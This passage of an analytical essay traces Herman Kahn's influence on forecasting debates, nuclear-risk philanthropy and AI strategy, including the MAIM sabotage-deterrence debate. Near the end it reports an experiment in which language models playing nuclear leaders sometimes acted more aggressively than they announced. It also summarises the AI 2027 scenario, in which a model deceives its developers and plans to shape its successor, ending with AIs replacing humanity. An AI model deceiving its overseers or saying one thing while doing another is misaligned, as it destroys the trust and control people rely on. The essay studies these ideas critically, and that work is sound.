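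Muehlhauser thinks more highly of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, because Tetlock asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers and could compare their answers with random guessing. But most of the results available by 2005 covered five years or less. They are weak evidence about forecasts that look as far ahead as those in *The Year 2000*, let alone about events with no precedent.

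Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was more optimistic in 2022. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and he wanted to answer people who dismissed all such claims on the grounds that past futurists had done badly. He had researchers collect predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These writers were famous for their stories, so he was not choosing people who had become famous for being right. He concluded that Asimov had got about half of his predictions for 30 or more years ahead right, many of them far from obvious. Clarke had a similar rate with less impressive successes, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky thought this record mediocre but far from hopeless, and expected more careful work on AI to do better.

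Karnofsky mentions Kahn only briefly, when he points readers to Albright's study. Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate would place them between Heinlein and Asimov, though the scoring methods differ too much for a real ranking. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people could make surprising predictions that came true, and he deliberately treated their awareness of their own uncertainty as a separate matter. Kahn and Wiener look respectable at making such predictions but poor at recognizing their uncertainty. A forecaster who is right half the time may be good enough for someone deciding whether to think about a danger at all, but false confidence can do great harm when someone is deciding how much to spend on the danger or what risks to accept to prevent it.

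The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others were too vague to grade. He did not grade Kahn. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied a few big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details and seldom examined their past mistakes. The better ones knew a field deeply and learned from their errors, though Luu picked them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

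Karnofsky and Luu disagree even when they assess the same forecaster, Kurzweil, who has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Karnofsky, drawing on other people's assessments, called Kurzweil's record between mediocre and fine, but Luu checked a published list of his predictions and put his accuracy at 7%. When assessments differ this much, a percentage depends as much on the choice of predictions and the standard of success as on the forecaster, so it would be unwise to make too much of Kahn's 45%.

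Luu is more useful on methods. Kurzweil, like Kahn and Wiener, extended trends in computing, but he looked mainly at the shape of the curve. Engineers at the time already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu says lecturers were teaching this to undergraduates. Albright's advice to follow steady trends should therefore apply only when the forecaster understands what keeps the trend going. Luu also accuses longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future in present decisions, of stretching the evidence to fit a story of accelerating growth. This criticism is about their reasoning, so better calibration on short-term questions would not answer it.

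### Mistaken races

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, drew a different lesson from Kahn's generation in his essay *Are you really in a race?* The essay is the first of ten posts on the *History of existential risk* page of EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Belfield was less interested in the quality of forecasts than in a false belief that many very clever people shared.

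Belfield's first case is the physicist Leo Szilárd, who helped persuade the American government to pursue an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. The second is Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND when its analysts feared a "missile gap." They expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1961. That year, American intelligence found four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield argues that both scares led the United States to sprint ahead alone and introduce dangerous weapons years early.

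Belfield names Kahn twice. He repeats Ellsberg's story of his first weeks at RAND, when he offered an opinion and Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted because it meant people there took even a newcomer's arguments seriously. Later, Belfield includes Kahn in a list of brilliant people who were mistaken and tells his readers they are no smarter. He does not examine what Kahn wrote about Soviet missiles.

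The story about Kahn matters to the argument because it describes a good intellectual habit. RAND's analysts criticised each other freely and worked extremely hard, and some doubted they would live long enough to collect a pension. This did not help when they all relied on the same wrong secret estimates. Belfield saw a similar atmosphere among people worried about AI. He feared that they might one day support an American rush to build artificial general intelligence because they wrongly believed China was about to build it first. He advised them to check that a race exists, be wary of secrecy and remember that governments cannot run such projects without experts.

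Two examples chosen because the race was imaginary cannot show how often races are imaginary. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. A false alarm also doesn't prove that the original decision was foolish. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it could justify a large effort, and Belfield accepts that the scientists may have been right to start, given what they knew. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly allows that not all sprints are mistaken and that not all mistaken ones are dangerous.

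There is a stronger case for checking again once a race has begun. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project when he learned in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States also kept building missiles in 1961. In both cases, good information had arrived, but the programmes no longer depended on the fear that had started them.

### After the first bomb

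Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, came much closer to Kahn's own subject. Its *Philanthropy to the right of boom* asks donors to support work on what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon. The "boom" is that first use, and work to its right on a timeline includes keeping a small nuclear war from growing, ending it, and protecting and feeding survivors.

The argument starts from Kahn's point that some nuclear wars are much worse than others. In one illustration, a terrorist bomb kills 100,000 people and an all-out war kills a billion, so preventing the war does 10,000 times as much good, all else being equal. In practice, the two events may also differ in how likely they are and in how much a donor can do about them. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a longer guide from 2023, adds a stronger reason to focus on large wars, arguing that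 damage grows faster than the size of the war because only the largest wars are likely to cause a severe nuclear winter or the collapse of civilisation.

Nobody knows which policies would best prevent such a war, so Founders Pledge recommends spreading money across approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Donors already support many efforts to stop the first bomb from going off. If those fail, work on limiting the war becomes most valuable, yet it receives at most a thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues, or about $1 million of the roughly $30 million a year that the guide estimates remained after a major donor withdrew.

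Founders Pledge mentions Kahn for a joke he liked to make, "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?", to show how little anyone can know about nuclear war from experience. The caricature of him as Dr. Strangelove may matter more. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, told Founders Pledge that people on the right avoid the subject because "they look like Dr. Strangelove." He said people on the left do not want to admit that a nuclear war might be controllable, because that could become an argument for new weapons. If Acton is right, the ridicule that Kahn attracted still discourages people from studying the problem he set out in *On Escalation*.

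The main objection, which Kahn also faced, is that making nuclear war seem winnable or survivable makes it more likely. Founders Pledge calls this a fair concern but replies that more popular policies also have unknown risks. For instance, a country with a much smaller arsenal might aim its remaining weapons at cities.

Suppose that work on limiting war reduced the expected damage from a nuclear war by a fifth. It would do more good than harm unless, as a side effect, it raised the chance of war by at least a quarter, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Nobody could detect a change of that size. The guide cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is around 1% a year, with a range of 0.1% to 10%.

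## AI strategists invoke Kahn, 2025–2026

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied Kahn's case for studying nuclear war to AI. It names his nuclear analysis as its model for "thinking about the unthinkable" and cites *On Thermonuclear War*, although the phrase comes from the title of his next book. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then at the AI company Scale AI. They want governments to think about one country gaining sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

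### How MAIM would work

A country with superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly invent weapons that nobody else could match, including some that could stop nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Or the country might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and promises would not reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for instance, that Russia would take comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

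So the rivals would try to sabotage the project before it was finished. They might start by spying, then secretly spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. In dire circumstances they might threaten targets unrelated to AI. If every major power expects such attacks, none should dare to seek sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think the world is already approaching it.

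*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence through the threat of sabotage will need help to stay stable. It recommends that governments tell each other which steps of sabotage would follow which provocations, so that each step shows a rival how alarmed the others are and that they are willing to go further. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and being open enough about the work inside them that nobody attacks out of ignorance.

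### Kahn's ladder without his shelters

The escalation ladder is the most obvious idea that Hendrycks and colleagues take from Kahn. He wrote his mainly to show leaders how many options they had, while Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their ladders to the other side. Kahn might have had reservations about that, because he criticized the gradual, predictable escalation in Vietnam. Gradual sabotage could also make later attacks harder, since the victim of a small cyberattack can find and fix the weakness before a larger attack comes.

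Hendrycks and colleagues modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction (MAD), which Kahn attacked. MAIM avoids his main objection because sabotage would destroy computers instead of populations, at least on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, and officials could stop at any point. By Kahn's own tests for a deterrent, MAIM is much easier to control than the Doomsday Machine but much less certain to work.

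MAIM keeps MAD's idea that countries are safer if they stay vulnerable. Kahn spent years opposing that idea and wanted shelters to protect civilians. The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the sabotage can succeed, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

Some of MAIM's main critics work at RAND, where Kahn began, and their alternatives are closer to him on this point. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse and harden its own projects, and prepare the whole society for AI-assisted attacks on services such as power and water. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also calls for a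 more resilient AI industry, and draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War.

Mazarr himself compares resilience to guaranteed retaliation, which he considers the true source of the nuclear peace. The comparison to civil defence comes from an observer. Kahn wanted shelters partly to make American threats believable, whereas Mazarr hopes resilience will make threats unnecessary.

### Finding the line

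Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because it has a clear red line, so everyone knows what triggers the response. AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear explosion. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps," and to arrive in some fields long before others. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, compares MAIM with established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and finds that it falls short in its current form.

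Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a usable line exists at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously and each generation builds the next. They add that a deterrent can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

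The power grid is an easier case, though, because the attacker and the victim both know when a grid goes down. A laboratory could pass from AI-assisted research to fully autonomous research by removing its last few human checks, with no change visible from outside, even in its electricity use. Time may also be short, since another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. Earlier lines would help a great deal, but rivals would have to trust each other enough to allow the inspections, and building that trust is much of the problem.

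### Would sabotage deter anyone?

MAIM also depends on what governments believe about each other. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country tempted to race must be confident that another major power takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop that country, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that governments believe all this. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it.

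Suppose a government thinks its rival has an 80% chance of noticing a secret project in time, an 80% chance of daring to attack if it notices, and an 80% chance of stopping the project if it attacks. The chance of being stopped is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. These invented figures show how a threat that looks strong at every stage can have only about an even chance of working. Mowshowitz also suspects that successful sabotage might delay the project by only a few months.

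A threat might fail to deter a government even if the government fully believed it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one that is attacked. In the example above, the country that races keeps a 49% chance of superintelligence, while the one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that worse attacks could follow the first, that defending against them would take money from research, and that the threat could at least push a country towards less dangerous methods. Their answer partly meets the objection, because a country that avoids a recursion can keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that attempts it puts the whole industry at risk.

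But the answer requires attacks that do serious damage, and attacking a nuclear power that way is dangerous. Kahn saw the same problem in American threats over Berlin. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think less force would be enough, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground and chip supply chains that are easy to block. They compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

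Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side is always ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical." That is a fair reply to critics who fault MAIM for failing MAD's tests, but it also means that MAD's long record is not evidence that MAIM would work.

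The two sides disagree most about where the danger comes from. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each government watches the other with near paranoia and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would produce this fear, with or without MAIM, and that their rules would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government could attack without a doctrine. But Mazarr finds little sign that American or Chinese officials yet expect a sudden, decisive defeat. If he is right, a public policy of sabotage could create the fear it was meant to manage. Kahn's critics made the same objection to planning for nuclear war. Mowshowitz usefully separates the claim that MAIM already exists from the claim that governments should adopt it, since they could reject the policy even if the first claim were true.

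### Misreading the signals

A clearly communicated escalation ladder helps only if the other side understands what each rung means. In *What Kahn Got Wrong*, Rob Tow (2026) argues that Kahn took this for granted. Tow, a former Cold War radar engineer who read Kahn as a teenager, still admires him for getting people to think about options between peace and apocalypse. But he says the ladder works only if both sides have similar ideas about warning, humiliation and acceptable risk. He thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev were alike enough, because both had seen war and ran disciplined states. Today, he argues, one side may offer a measured warning that the other takes as an insult, or as proof that it can safely push further.

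Tow probably makes the Cold War sound too orderly, since the CIA failed to predict that Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba. But that failure strengthens his general point, because even the leaders he considers easiest to read were hard to predict.

Tow writes about Iran and Taiwan, but an observer can easily apply his point to MAIM. American officials might damage a Chinese training run to warn against a recursion, and Chinese officials might conclude that the Americans simply wanted to keep China behind. Tow also stresses that a signal reaches several audiences at once. With AI, private companies are another audience, because they do most of the research. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave this as one reason AI needs its own frameworks for managing risk, in contrast to nuclear technology, which governments developed and tightly controlled.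 An attack on a data centre would hit a company and its customers as well as a government, and each might demand a different response.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Keith Payne who wrote about Soviet war plans) tried Kahn's ladder on AI models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. He reduced Kahn's 44 rungs to 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch, and described them in words without numbering them. Each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

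The models used the language of rungs, and all of them treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold. Payne concludes that the games support Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as escalation stays under control. This support is weak because the instructions included the terms "action rung" and "escalation control," and the models' training data presumably included plenty of Cold War strategy. The models may therefore have been repeating Kahn's theory more than confirming it.

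At low levels of conflict in the games, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. After threats or attacks at the nuclear level, opponents backed down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none against the other models, but with a time limit it won 75% of its games against them. In games with a time limit, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes jumped straight from conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Each model played only twelve games against its rivals, so the win rates are rough, and human leaders may behave differently. Still, a government that believes its rival is months from superintelligence also faces a deadline, and an escalation ladder gives little warning when an opponent skips rungs.

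### A story about 2027

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a current example of detailed scenario writing. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain until October 2027, when people discover that its most advanced model has been deceiving them and planning to shape its successor. A committee must then decide whether to continue, and the scenario has two endings, one in which it continues and AIs eventually replace humanity, and one in which a slowdown keeps humans in control. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, urges governments to study such scenarios as they once wargamed nuclear confrontations. He does not mention Kahn, so any more specific comparison with Kahn's work is an observer's, not his.

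A story about AI makes people decide what they would do next, as Kahn's crises did for his lecture audiences. A government can aim to "win the race" without deciding whether it would use a one-year lead to, for example, bomb its rival's data centres, share the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth. Someone writing the story has to choose before starting the next chapter. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were highly uncertain, but hoped their story would be close enough to reality to help people prepare.

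Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Readers can easily forget this, because vivid details make a story more convincing. Readers also disagree about what kind of work *AI 2027* is. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was "a scenario forecast" and one of many possibilities, while Pethokoukis considers it more of a thought experiment. Inference Magazine's review says people can read it as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to convert them to the "millenarian thought" behind it, and recommends doing both.

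In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they describe do not happen. But a story can influence people in ways its authors do not intend. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read their work. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. He may well have had this concern already, but Belfield feared that this kind of reasoning could start a mistaken race.

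A later scenario by one of the co-authors is openly a recommendation. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes "Plan A", in which AIs would monitor one another while researchers develop honest and cooperative ones, which would then work on making more powerful systems safe. In this scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. As Green said of Kahn's casualty estimates, readers cannot judge such a figure without seeing how the author arrived at it.
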